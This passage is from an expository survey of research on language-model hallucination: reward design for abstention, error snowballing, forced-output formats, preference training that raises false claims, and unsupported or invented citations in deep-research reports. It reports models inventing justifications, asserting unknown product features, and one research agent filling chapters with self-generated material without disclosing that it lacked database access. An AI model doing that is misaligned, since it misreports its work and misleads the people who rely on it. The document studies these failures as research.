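Reasoning models have a similar weakness. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared them with their instruction-tuned versions, using a prompt that warned that information might be missing. The gap between how well a model answered and how well it abstained was larger in the reasoning models, even though they identified the missing information early in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but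 fail to abstain when it isn't. The problem therefore seems to be mostly in what the models do after they detect that information is missing.

### Two reward values and three

Training for correctness usually distinguishes only right answers from everything else. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared this with a reward that has a separate value for declining:

| Response | Two-valued reward | Three-valued reward |
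|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +1 | +1 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −1 | −1 |

They used a common training method called GRPO, in which the model responds to each question several times and each response competes with the others. Its "advantage" is

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero. For two invented groups of four responses, the advantages are:

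| Group | Response | Two-valued | Three-valued |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "I don't know", three wrong | "I don't know" | 0 | +1.73 |
| | Wrong | 0 | −0.58 |
| Two right, one "I don't know", one wrong | Right | +1.00 | +0.90 |
| | "I don't know" | −1.00 | −0.30 |
| | Wrong | −1.00 | −1.51 |

With two reward values, declining gains nothing when every attempted answer in a group is wrong. When one is right, training discourages declining as much as it discourages a wrong answer. Neither case encourages declining, so it tends to disappear. With three values, declining becomes more likely when wrong answers outnumber right ones, and less likely in the reverse case. This matches the 50% threshold for a one-point penalty.

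GRPO partly prevents a larger penalty for wrong answers from making the model more cautious. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) prove in *EchoSpec* that when a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. The +1.73 and −0.58 in the table would be the same for a penalty of 0.1 or 9. A penalty of 0.1 implies a confidence threshold of only 9%, yet in their experiment it raised abstention on answerable questions to 61–79% within 50 training steps. They fixed this by leaving out the division.

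### What the third value costs

Wei and colleagues trained small Llama and Qwen models on CRAG, a set of factual questions. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG when it also had retrieved documents:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Supervised, on the correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| Two-valued reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
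| Three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Adding the third reward value halved the wrong answers compared with the two-valued reward, but it also lowered right answers by 3.7 points. The model answered 76% of the questions instead of nearly all of them.

The model lost more right answers on harder questions. On Musique, where an answer takes several steps, right answers fell from 26.1% to 15.0% and wrong ones from 73.7% to 15.9%, so the model answered less than a third of the questions. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. With a penalty of 4 for each wrong answer, the three-valued model would score below zero even on CRAG.

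Wei and colleagues also tried other rewards for declining. A reward of +0.5 reduced wrong answers on CRAG to 15.8% but also reduced right ones to 50.5%, while −0.5 raised wrong answers to 26.9% and right ones only to 57.7%. The neutral reward of 0 gave the largest margin of right answers over wrong ones, which is the measure that reward directly optimises.

The reward depends only on whether an answer is correct, as the grading did in Joren and colleagues' experiments. This training can therefore reduce false answers without teaching a model to stay within its documents.

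### When assistant training increases abstention

Assistant training can also make models abstain more. Yeh and Li's instruction-tuned models declined to answer far more often than the base models did, and the earlier stages of Tülu's training mostly raised abstention too. But much of the added abstention has little to do with whether an answer is available.

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) gave models questions with "Unknown" among the options. Instruction tuning made the models more accurate, but it also made them choose "Unknown" more often on answerable questions, at a rate of 34.5%. They chose it more often on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, so the choice wasn't random. The paper suggests that models learn from many training examples that "Unknown" is usually acceptable when a question takes some reasoning.

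Current commercial models differ widely in how often they decline to answer, but their abstention rates depend only weakly on whether the correct answer is available. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, once with the correct answer among the options and once with a wrong option in its place. With the correct answer present, two ChatGPT models almost never abstained, while a third, ChatGPT Astra, abstained 63.0% of the time. The Claude models ranged from 36.1% to 48.5%. Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points on average, and by 11 at most.

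*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) reports training models to decline questions about images that lacked the necessary evidence. Two of the training methods raised refusal rates to 83.9–94.9%, but some of the responses were mixed rather than complete refusals. The models still described images normally when asked.

### Search agents

Search agents decide what to look up and when to stop, so they often finish a search without an answer. In *BAPO*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a version trained by reinforcement learning to search and give correct answers. On a small set of 80 questions, training raised right answers from 41% to 51% and cut "I don't know" from 19% to 4%. Wrong answers also rose, from 40% to 45%, so the agent had become somewhat worse at admitting when it had not found an answer.

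Yang and colleagues tested missing evidence more directly by hiding the passages in the agent's copy of Wikipedia that gave the answer. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of these questions. Training it with a reward for exactly matching the correct answer cut this to 3–14% within 100 steps, even though the prompt allowed abstention.

Rewarding an agent for declining to answer can easily make it decline too often. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for declining. An agent with no earlier training in search ended up declining 99.9% of the time. GRPO probably contributed, because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so in a group without a right answer, 0.05 can affect training as strongly as a full point.

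An agent that had first learned to search from a stronger model's examples did not collapse in this way. Zhang and colleagues gave that agent a larger reward for declining to answer questions that an earlier version usually got wrong. The share of its answers that were correct rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, while the share of all questions it answered correctly fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%. Liu and colleagues had a similar problem with agents that declined too readily, and mostly withheld the reward for declining until accuracy stopped improving.

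Adding unanswerable questions to the training data worked less reliably for search than Shi and colleagues had found for mathematics. When these made up 30% of the training questions, Zhang and colleagues' agent declined 52.2% of ordinary test questions if it started untrained, and 1.8% if it had already learned to search. A search agent has to judge whether another query might still find the answer, whereas a missing number is visible in a mathematics problem.

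It isn't clear how well any of these methods handles missing evidence. Yang and colleagues ran Zhang's released agent with the relevant passages hidden and recorded no abstentions. However, their scoring may have missed the agent's usual phrase for abstaining, "not enough information", so this result needs checking.

The researchers' own agent, trained partly on questions with hidden evidence, abstained on 37.6% of such questions and on 27.8% when the evidence was available. Before this training, the model abstained on about 49% with the evidence hidden. A version built on Llama distinguished the two cases better, abstaining on 52.5% with the evidence hidden and 25.0% with it available, but that result comes from a single training run.

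Two other designs reward more than a bare refusal. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also rewards a model for explaining what is missing, and reports only a small increase in unnecessary refusals. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, reward support from the documents instead of correctness alone. In half of their training examples, they replace the supporting passages with related but useless ones, so the model can't simply learn to decline when the passages are off topic.

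Zhao and colleagues' model must either quote the sentences that support its answer or mark the answer as coming from its own memory. If it chooses the wrong option, it gets 0.5 points in total, even if the answer is true. If it correctly chooses memory, it gets 1.5 points whether its answer is right, wrong or missing.

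## How fluent, confident wording makes gap-filling worse

Training affects how willing a model is to answer, but once it starts writing, its own words also influence what it adds next, as "founded in" did in the Harlow example. Confident wording may earn better ratings from people, which developers then use in training, and it may keep readers from noticing an unsupported claim. Because wording could hide such claims without causing them, experiments in which researchers change the wording are better evidence of cause than observations that confident or long answers contain more errors.

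### Early commitments

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions that a model can't reliably answer in one step. The questions, split equally among three types, asked whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, or whether a list of flights connected two cities. The models still began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT got about 40% of the questions right and GPT-4 about 17%.

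After a wrong first word, the models invented a justification. Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing, because the model makes a further false claim to stay consistent with an earlier one. GPT-4 denied that 10,733 is prime and gave its factors as 3 and 3577. In a new conversation, it correctly answered that 10,733 is not divisible by 3. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false justifications when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. These rates may somewhat overstate how well the models recognize their errors, because every claim in the check was false and a model that tended to answer "no" would also have scored well.

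When the researchers added "Let's think step by step", the models reasoned before answering. Errors disappeared on the senator questions and fell to at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights. This supports the idea that answering too early caused the errors, although working in steps also gives a model more computation to solve the problem, and the researchers didn't swap the first word of an answer to see what followed. Today's reasoning models work in steps by default, so this version of the problem is probably less common now.

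Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, took 111 wrong answers from three assistant models, replaced the first wrong fact in each with the correct one, and had the model continue from there. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Substituting a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much, perhaps because any change breaks the link to the errors that originally followed. When asked for the fact on its own, the models got only 2 of the 111 right.

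So the later text did depend on the earlier text, but it did not replace an answer the models could otherwise have given. The question of when Harlow was founded is more like these questions than the ones about prime numbers, because the model has no better answer to give.

An output format can commit a model to giving an answer before it writes anything. *PhantomFill* (2026) tested models on inputs that contained no evidence on the point in question, changing only the output format. In ordinary prose, models often reported that there was no evidence. The paper also tested JSON, a format with named fields that other software can read. When the JSON required a value for customer sentiment and had no option for "no evidence", one model invented a value in all 40 trials. GPT-5.5 and all nine open models tested invented values every time under the required-field format. With these fields, an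 instruction meant to prevent invention had no effect on four of six models.

This is the clearest evidence that the format of an answer can cause gap-filling, since nothing else changed. It is also an extreme case, because the model has no honest way to fill in a field that accepts only a fixed list of values. Much of the blame therefore lies with whoever designed the form. A prose template with a heading such as "Company history" would presumably have a weaker effect, because the model can still write that the document gives no history.

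### Late errors in long answers

If one unsupported claim leads to another, errors should become more common as an answer goes on. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, tested this with summaries of supplied documents. They split each summary into single facts, and an entailment model scored each fact from 0 to 1 by how well the best-matching part of the document supported it. These are the average scores for long summaries of documents of about 7,000 tokens:

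| Summaries by | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, summarising in sections and merging | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Llama's scores dropped at the end of its summaries for every document length and subject area the researchers tried. Part of the drop could come from the scoring, because a closing sentence often draws on several passages and the entailment model compared each fact with one part of the document at a time. But the scores of human-written news summaries recovered towards the end, so the drop isn't just a feature of summaries.

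Yang and colleagues suggest that as a summary gets longer, models attend more to their own text and less to the document. This shift occurred in most of the models but not in Mistral, which fits the results. The evidence is only correlational, because the models differ in many other ways.

A simpler explanation is that the model runs out of things it can reliably write. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write biographies without documents and changed only the requested length. The share of facts they could confirm fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. One 200-word biography of an Indian judge added that he became chief justice in 2009, although the 100-word version had given the date as February 2010.

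To test for snowballing, where one error leads to others, researchers planted an error in the first sentence of a biography, for instance by moving Harrison Ford's birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943. Accuracy in the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and accuracy across everything after the first sentence rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%. This is limited evidence against snowballing, because little else in a biography depends on the exact date of birth, so a false date is unlikely to lead the model to invent other details.

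Their test of whether the model runs out of facts is more convincing. GPT-4o wrote either 400 words on one part of a person's life or 200 words on each of two parts, and the researchers combined the results so that both versions covered the same topics at the same total length. Spreading the words over two topics raised accuracy by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points. In a separate test, making the earlier text longer barely affected the accuracy of a new section, so length alone does not explain the lower accuracy.

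Answer length matters a lot when documents are thin, because a page with 100 words' worth of facts can't support a 500-word answer. Similarly, *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) reports that models describing images began to invent details earlier when the images were cropped to about a third of their area.

The strongest recent case for snowballing comes from Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*. Its abstract begins "Bigger language models are less reliable", which goes further than the results. The study measured how often claims were unsupported at the start of a long answer and how much that share had grown, relative to its starting value, by the end. The last column follows from the other two:

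| Model | Unsupported at the start | Relative rise | Unsupported at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.0% | 13.9% | about 72% |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.5% | 86.6% | about 49% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.1% | 152.8% | about 28% |

The largest model has by far the steepest relative rise in unsupported claims from the start of an answer to the end, but it makes fewer of them than the smaller models at both points. Its rise in percentage points is also smaller than the 4B model's. These results suggest that a larger model's low rate of unsupported claims early in an answer is a poor guide to its rate at the end.

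Chakrabarti also found that an unsupported claim made the next claim 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported in the smallest model and 1.71 times as likely in the 8B model. By itself this proves little, because a difficult part of a topic would produce several errors in a row anyway. Chakrabarti therefore intervened while the models were writing, with the help of a stronger model. For each word the model might write next, the disagreement between the two is

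δ = log(model's probability) − log(stronger model's probability)

Where the two models diverged, the intervention made δ vary less from word to word without changing its average. This removed 35% to 74% of the unsupported claims in the rest of the answer. Applying it only to the text between one unsupported claim and the next prevented 21% to 60% of those next claims. So what happens after an error seems to affect whether another follows. But the stronger model determines which words become less likely, so the intervention may also prevent errors by adding information the smaller model lacks.

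Other results differ on how strongly early errors lead to later ones. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026), researchers altered the earlier part of long answers and found that the accuracy of the rest depended strongly on whether that part was correct. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), planting more errors in the history of a task with many turns lowered accuracy at turn 100, even for large models that don't reason first. By contrast, *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) reports that an unfaithful sentence only weakly predicted whether the next one would be unfaithful.

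Errors may spread when later claims build on earlier ones but spread little through a list of separate facts, which would reconcile these findings. For example, an invented founding year for Harlow might lead to an invented anniversary but not to a wrong staff count.

### What people reward

Developers often train models on human judgements of which answers are better. If people prefer complete, confident answers, this training can encourage models to fill gaps even when nobody has asked them to.

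Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to score the quality of model-written news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and another group to mark specific errors in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score more than any other fault. Factual errors and misstatements of the supplied text lowered it much less. A model trained on such scores would learn to invent something plausible rather than admit a gap.

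The researchers then changed the style with hidden instructions, such as to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or to respond cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. They checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed some of the factual errors the researchers found, and missed more in assertive text. Assertiveness also correlated with the overall quality score at 0.68, but this can't show whether people like an answer because it is assertive or call it assertive because it is good.

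The cautious instruction raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining answers tended to be shorter. The researchers found fewer factual errors in these answers than in ordinary ones, but the crowdworkers thought there were more. This suggests that style can affect how much a model claims as well as how its claims sound. But telling a model to act as if it is unfamiliar with a topic also encourages it to leave things out, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

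Hosking and colleagues have only preliminary evidence that training passes these preferences on to models. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models with the same quality rating, but the models also differed in many other ways.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, compared the same models before and after such training. They take their title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for statements made without regard to whether they are true. In their main experiment, a model helped a shopper who wanted a certain feature, such as 5G support in a phone. The model had a table of product details, and in some cases the table gave no value for that feature in the cheapest item. These are Llama-3-8B's claims in those cases:

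| Claim about the missing feature | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Unknown | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| The product lacks it | 16.8% | 5.8% |

A table with a missing entry provides thin evidence, so this is a direct example of gap-filling. Training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction raised the share of responses receiving the top rating to more than 80%.

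Liang and colleagues also asked the model, in multiple-choice form, whether the product had the feature, and used the probability of its answer as an estimate of its belief. Their "Bullshit Index" is

BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between that probability and what the model told the shopper. It is 0 if the claims follow the estimated belief exactly and 1 if the two are unrelated. Training raised it by about 0.29. The researchers conclude that the model had not become much more confused about the products but had become less committed to reporting what it could tell about them. This resembles the reasoning models that detect missing information and answer anyway.

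The experiment changed the training, not the wording, so it can't show how much of the effect comes from a confident style. A shopper also naturally hopes that the cheapest product has the right feature, which makes a false "yes" unusually rewarding. In a broader test with 2,400 advice scenarios, unverified claims rose by only about 9%, compared with 56% in the shopping experiment. Preference training doesn't always have this effect, and in Kirichenko and colleagues' tests of Tülu 3, it mostly increased abstention.

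### Fluency against attribution

Making an answer read well may also conflict directly with keeping it close to its evidence. *Characterizing Attribution and Fluency Tradeoffs for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Aksitov, Chang and colleagues, 2023) tested for this conflict in Google's PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The models continued 100 conversations, with or without a passage that contained the answer. The researchers defined attribution as whether the passage supported the reply, and fluency as whether the reply made sense in the conversation, which is different from confident or polished wording.

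People rated 400 replies, and their ratings were used to check the automatic scorers that rated the rest. The attribution scorer matched human ratings 75% of the time when it was given the whole passage at once and 87% when it was given two sentences at a time. Human ratings were only about 93% consistent between two ways of presenting the replies. The fluency scorer was wrong about 4% of the time.

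Aksitov and colleagues found no general trade-off between how well a model's replies were supported by evidence and how much sense they made when the model had both the whole conversation and the right passage. Larger models did better on both measures, and so did models that always picked the most probable word instead of drawing at random. But when the researchers limited the size of the context, removing a turn of the conversation for each piece of evidence they added, replies became better supported and made less sense.

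That result is almost inevitable, since a model that can't see the conversation will struggle to continue it. The researchers also concluded from this experiment that retrieving several passages instead of one often improves attribution but reduces fluency. They simulated the retrieval by combining results with and without the right passage. PaLM could also handle only about 2,000 tokens, while models with room for 200,000 can usually fit both the conversation and the evidence.

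Their last experiment is more useful for products. They collected seven replies to each conversation, using seven different prompts, and chose one automatically. Choosing the best-supported reply gave higher attribution but lower fluency than first discarding the replies that made little sense. To compare the two, they used a combined score,

F1 = 2 × fluency × attribution / (fluency + attribution)

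which is low if either part is low. Choosing among several replies raised this score enough for the 8-billion-parameter model to match the 540-billion one without selection. A system can therefore reduce the conflict by writing several answers and checking each against its sources.

Ratings of early AI search engines suggest that users may not favour the best-supported answers. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) reports that people found the answers fluent and useful although many of the citations did not support them. Systems with more accurate citations tended to be rated less useful. This is only a correlation, and the researchers suspect that these systems copied or closely paraphrased web pages, which makes an answer easy to support but less helpful.

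### Confidence, length and trust

An unsupported claim does less harm if readers can recognize it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge an answer from its wording. They showed 301 people questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The questions were either mostly too specialised for participants to judge from their own knowledge, or trivia they had agreed not to look up.

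The researchers measured how often people gave a right answer a higher rating than a wrong one, where guessing would score 0.5. People who read the models' normal explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' own probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the text conveyed very little of it to readers.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations' stated confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and their length, from a bare statement of about nine words to a full explanation of roughly 60 to 115. People trusted the longer explanations more but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, a difference too small to show that the long explanations made them worse.

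Length may even be a reason for suspicion. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that hallucinated answers tend to be longer, and that length alone detects them about as well as some much more complicated methods. Length doesn't necessarily cause the errors, since harder questions could lead to both. Still, readers who find longer answers more convincing may be trusting the ones that are more likely to be wrong.

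Hedged wording helps if it matches the model's confidence. People gave lower ratings to answers that began with "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the wording had matched the model's own probability, with doubtful wording for doubtful answers. There, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers simulated this from existing ratings instead of running a new trial, so it is less certain that a product would get the same benefit.

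The necessary probabilities are less reliable when documents are thin, as Rayeed and colleagues found with near-miss pages. Chakrabarti found a related problem with semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it answers several times. It was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run. A hedge based on the model's uncertainty might therefore appear on the first invented detail but not on the details built on it.

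Readers also can't tell from a claim's probability of being right whether it came from the document. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments had no source documents, so the experiments can't show whether people would notice a change from sourced to unsourced sentences.

Matching the hedges to the model's confidence helped participants judge when to trust it, but did not improve the answers they chose in the multiple-choice tests, probably because they had no other source to consult. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right in 39% of those cases. People who have the documents could check a doubtful claim if the wording gives them a reason to.

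## Unsupported claims in long research reports

The people in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments had no documents to check an answer against. Research agents give their readers links to sources. A research agent is a language model that searches the web many times, reads what it finds and writes a long report. The large AI companies all offer one, usually as a "deep research" mode. But the links don't reliably show which claims have support, and a long report gives the model many more gaps to fill than a short answer does.

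### Where the gaps come from

A report usually follows an outline, and every heading needs text whether or not the agent has found anything to put there. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Oppo's AI agent team, 2025) gives an example. Perplexity's agent had to review twenty years of research on chemicals that slow the corrosion of carbon steel, using publication databases and statistical models. It planned 13 goals and 11 chapters but could not access the databases. It kept the plan and filled the chapters with material it had generated itself, rather than shortening the report or disclosing the problem.

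Some requests include work that an agent can't do by searching the web. One of the Oppo team's tasks called for interviews with five to eight industry experts. An agent can leave out the interviews and explain why, but the report then looks unfinished.

An agent that reads hundreds of pages usually can't keep them all in its context, so it takes notes and writes from those. If a note leaves out a qualifier such as "most", the qualifier will be missing from every later step. Repeated paraphrasing can also make a claim's wording progressively stronger, as in Belem and colleagues' test. An unsupported claim in the notes may also lead to others.

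An agent may also skip the search. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) gave models ten biomedical search tools and asked them questions that medical researchers have not settled. On a set of 525 hard questions, Zhipu's GLM-5.1 used no tools for 65% and DeepSeek-V4 for 62%, compared with 22% for Alibaba's Qwen3.6. In many of these cases the models declined to answer, which is reasonable when nobody knows the answer. But on a larger, easier set, DeepSeek-V4 used no tools for 31.3% of the questions and declined fewer than 1%, so it must have answered nearly all of that 31.3% from memory.

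### Counting invented content

The Oppo team built its test, FINDER, from 100 existing research tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. Seven experts made the tasks longer and more specific, and the team added 419 checklist items for grading. One original task was a single question about how people's need for definite answers affects their acceptance of misinformation. The new version also requires at least 6,000 words, at least 30 references from peer-reviewed journals, and eight named sections, including methodology and results. This puts a lot of pressure on an agent to produce text for every part.

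The team then collected about 1,000 reports from various agents. Five language models described what had gone wrong in them, and human experts helped merge the descriptions into 14 types of failure, a classification called DEFT. The most common type, at 18.95% of all failures, was invented content, such as made-up data, methods or case studies that make a report seem expert. The second most common, at 16.30%, was failing to gather enough outside information.

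The 18.95% is a share of the recorded failures, not of all claims or reports. The team's name for this type of failure, "strategic content fabrication", suggests an intention that the study doesn't demonstrate.

Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was asked for an essay comparing the investors Duan Yongping, Warren Buffett and Charlie Munger, with "authoritative empirical data support". Its essay said that Duan's family fund had an audited return of 30.2% a year from 2003 to 2023. Duan invests privately and detailed results are generally not public, so the team thinks Kimi probably invented the number. It could still be right by accident, but readers can't check it.

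The team also scored each agent on three groups of failures: reasoning, retrieval and writing. With E failures in a group across D tasks, the score is

S = D × cos(E/D × π/2)

A score of 100 therefore means no failures in 100 tasks. The writing scores work out to 87 failures for Kimi K2, which scored 20.28, and 29 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent, which scored 89.80. Kimi had slightly fewer reasoning failures than Gemini (23 compared with 29), so its trouble with writing didn't come from misunderstanding the tasks. Writing failures also include padding, poor structure and the wrong format, so the counts don't measure invented claims alone.

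Reports with invented content also tended to involve too little searching. This fits the idea that agents invent content to fill gaps, but the analysis shows only a correlation.

Language models did much of the grading, and they can mislabel recent facts as fabricated. In one published example, Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled "Obsidian Bases", a plugin for the note-taking app Obsidian, as an agent's fabrication, although Obsidian released a plugin called Bases in 2025. It also labeled two events dated July 2025 as false future events, although the study came out in December 2025. The judge apparently relied on its own outdated memory. This analysis helped develop the categories but was not part of the final count. In a later check on two agents, another Gemini model and human experts agreed closely on the writing failures, with chance-corrected scores of about 0.90 and 0.92.

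### Matching each statement to the sources

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly how much of a report lacks support, which a count of failures doesn't show. It tested public search and research products on 303 questions. Of these, 168 were about debated issues, and experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology contributed the other 135.

Their software splits an answer into statements and labels each one as relevant to the question or not. It downloads the pages the answer lists as sources. A judge model, GPT-5 by default, then decides for every pair of statement and source whether the source supports the statement. The result is a grid with a row for each statement and a column for each source. A second grid of the same shape records which sources each statement actually cites. Comparing the grids gives two measures:

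unsupported share = relevant statements that no listed source supports / all relevant statements

citation accuracy = citations whose source supports the statement / all citations

In the researchers' example, an answer has seven statements and five sources. Six of the statements are relevant, and one of those has no support in any source, so the unsupported share is 1/6, or 17%. The answer contains seven citations, and four of them lead to a page that supports the statement, so citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. Citation accuracy can be low even when few statements are unsupported, because an answer may cite the wrong page for a claim that another listed page supports.

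These are the results from August 2025:

| Product | Statements per answer | Relevant | Relevant but unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Copilot, search | 10.5 | 79.3% | 23.1% |
| You.com, search | 13.9 | 75.5% | 30.8% |
| Perplexity, search | 18.8 | 82.0% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4.5, search | 12.0 | 85.4% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5, search | 34.9 | 41.1% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5, deep research | 141.6 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
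| Gemini, deep research | 23.9 | 12.4% | 53.6% |
| You.com, ARI research agent | 39.06 | 37.15% | 62.85% |
| You.com, deep research | 52.7 | 45.5% | 74.6% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 36.7 | 13.2% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 30.1 | 22.5% | 97.5% |

Most of the research modes had a higher share of unsupported statements than the ordinary search modes, but GPT-5's had the lowest share of all, at 12.5%. A long report can still contain many unsupported statements when the share is low. If GPT-5's reports contain about 124 relevant statements each, roughly 15 of them are unsupported. Perplexity's share was 97.5%, but its reports contain only about seven relevant statements each, so no more than about seven are unsupported.

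The Perplexity figure is also a poor measure of the report as a whole. About 0.2 citations per statement and a citation accuracy of 58% imply three or four correct citations in each report. But if 97.5% of the relevant statements are unsupported, only about one report in six contains a supported relevant statement. Most of the correct citations must therefore belong to statements that the judge labelled irrelevant. Background facts are a normal part of a research report, so leaving them out may be misleading.

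Another oddity is that the relevant and unsupported shares add up to exactly 100% for each of GPT-5's two modes and for You.com's ARI. Nothing in the definitions explains this, so some of these figures may not measure what the column headings suggest.

The judge, GPT-5, is another source of error. Its verdicts had a correlation of only 0.62 with human labels on 100 pairs, and the products it judged included OpenAI's own. The software also failed to read about 15% of the pages, so claims that depended on them would count as unsupported. The very large differences between products are probably real, but the exact percentages are doubtful, and the products have changed since 2025.

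### Three faults that look alike

Reports on "citation errors" often combine faults that have different causes and need different checks. Suppose a research report includes the claim that Harlow Instruments opened in 1987:

| Fault | What the report contains | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The link does not exist | A link to a company history page that nobody ever published | Open the link and look for old copies |
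| The source does not support the claim | A link to a real article about Harlow's move to York | Read the article |
| The claim has no citation | No link at all | Compare the claim with everything the agent read |

The year 1987 could still be correct despite any of these faults. Some of them also don't show that the year came from the model's memory, because the agent may have read it on a page it didn't cite.

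### Links to pages that never existed

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, used the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, to separate invented links from dead ones. They classed a failed link as stale if the archive had a copy from any date, and as hallucinated if it had none.

Across ten systems from 2024 and 2025, 3% to 13% of links were hallucinated by this definition. Gemini 2.5 Pro's research agent had a rate of 13.3%, while OpenAI's had a rate of 3.5%, lower than six of the eight models that used ordinary web search. Comparing the two agents' combined rate of 10.7% with the search models' 4.8% is misleading because Gemini's agent supplied almost three quarters of the agents' links. About two thirds of the failed links from OpenAI's agent were to pages that had once existed.

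Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent may combine the address patterns of pages it has retrieved into a plausible new address, while OpenAI's agent may be limited to pages it has visited. They could not inspect either system to check. They describe their hallucination rates as lower bounds, but the rates could be too high because a real page that the archive never saved would also count as hallucinated.

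Broken links are fairly easy to fix. The researchers gave three models a small program that tests links and let them use it to correct their answers to 435 questions. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visits. After using the program, 7.5% of the links from the smaller GPT-5 nano were still broken, because it kept proposing links the program had already flagged.

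A working link only shows that a page exists. A model trying to remove broken links might replace one with a live page that doesn't support the claim, and this experiment did not check for that.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

Jeong's biomedical agents invented only about 35 of the 4,863 article and trial identifiers they cited, or 0.7%. Jeong's first count was more than ten times too high because it included temporary database refusals as missing records.

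But 15.9% of the real citations led to a paper that did not support the claim. In one case, a model reported that a Covid vaccine had remained about 91% effective against symptomatic illness. The figure was roughly right, and the model named the correct trial in its text, but the article number it gave belongs to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine.

Some of these wrong papers may be invented references. PubMed, the main index of medical articles, numbers its records more or less consecutively, so a made-up number will usually belong to a real article. Clinical trial registration numbers have far more unused values, so a made-up one is much more likely to match no record. This fits Jeong's results, in which most of the invented identifiers from GLM-5.1, the worst of the three models, were trial numbers. Checking whether a reference exists therefore catches fewer inventions in PubMed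 than on the open web, where a made-up address seldom leads to a page.

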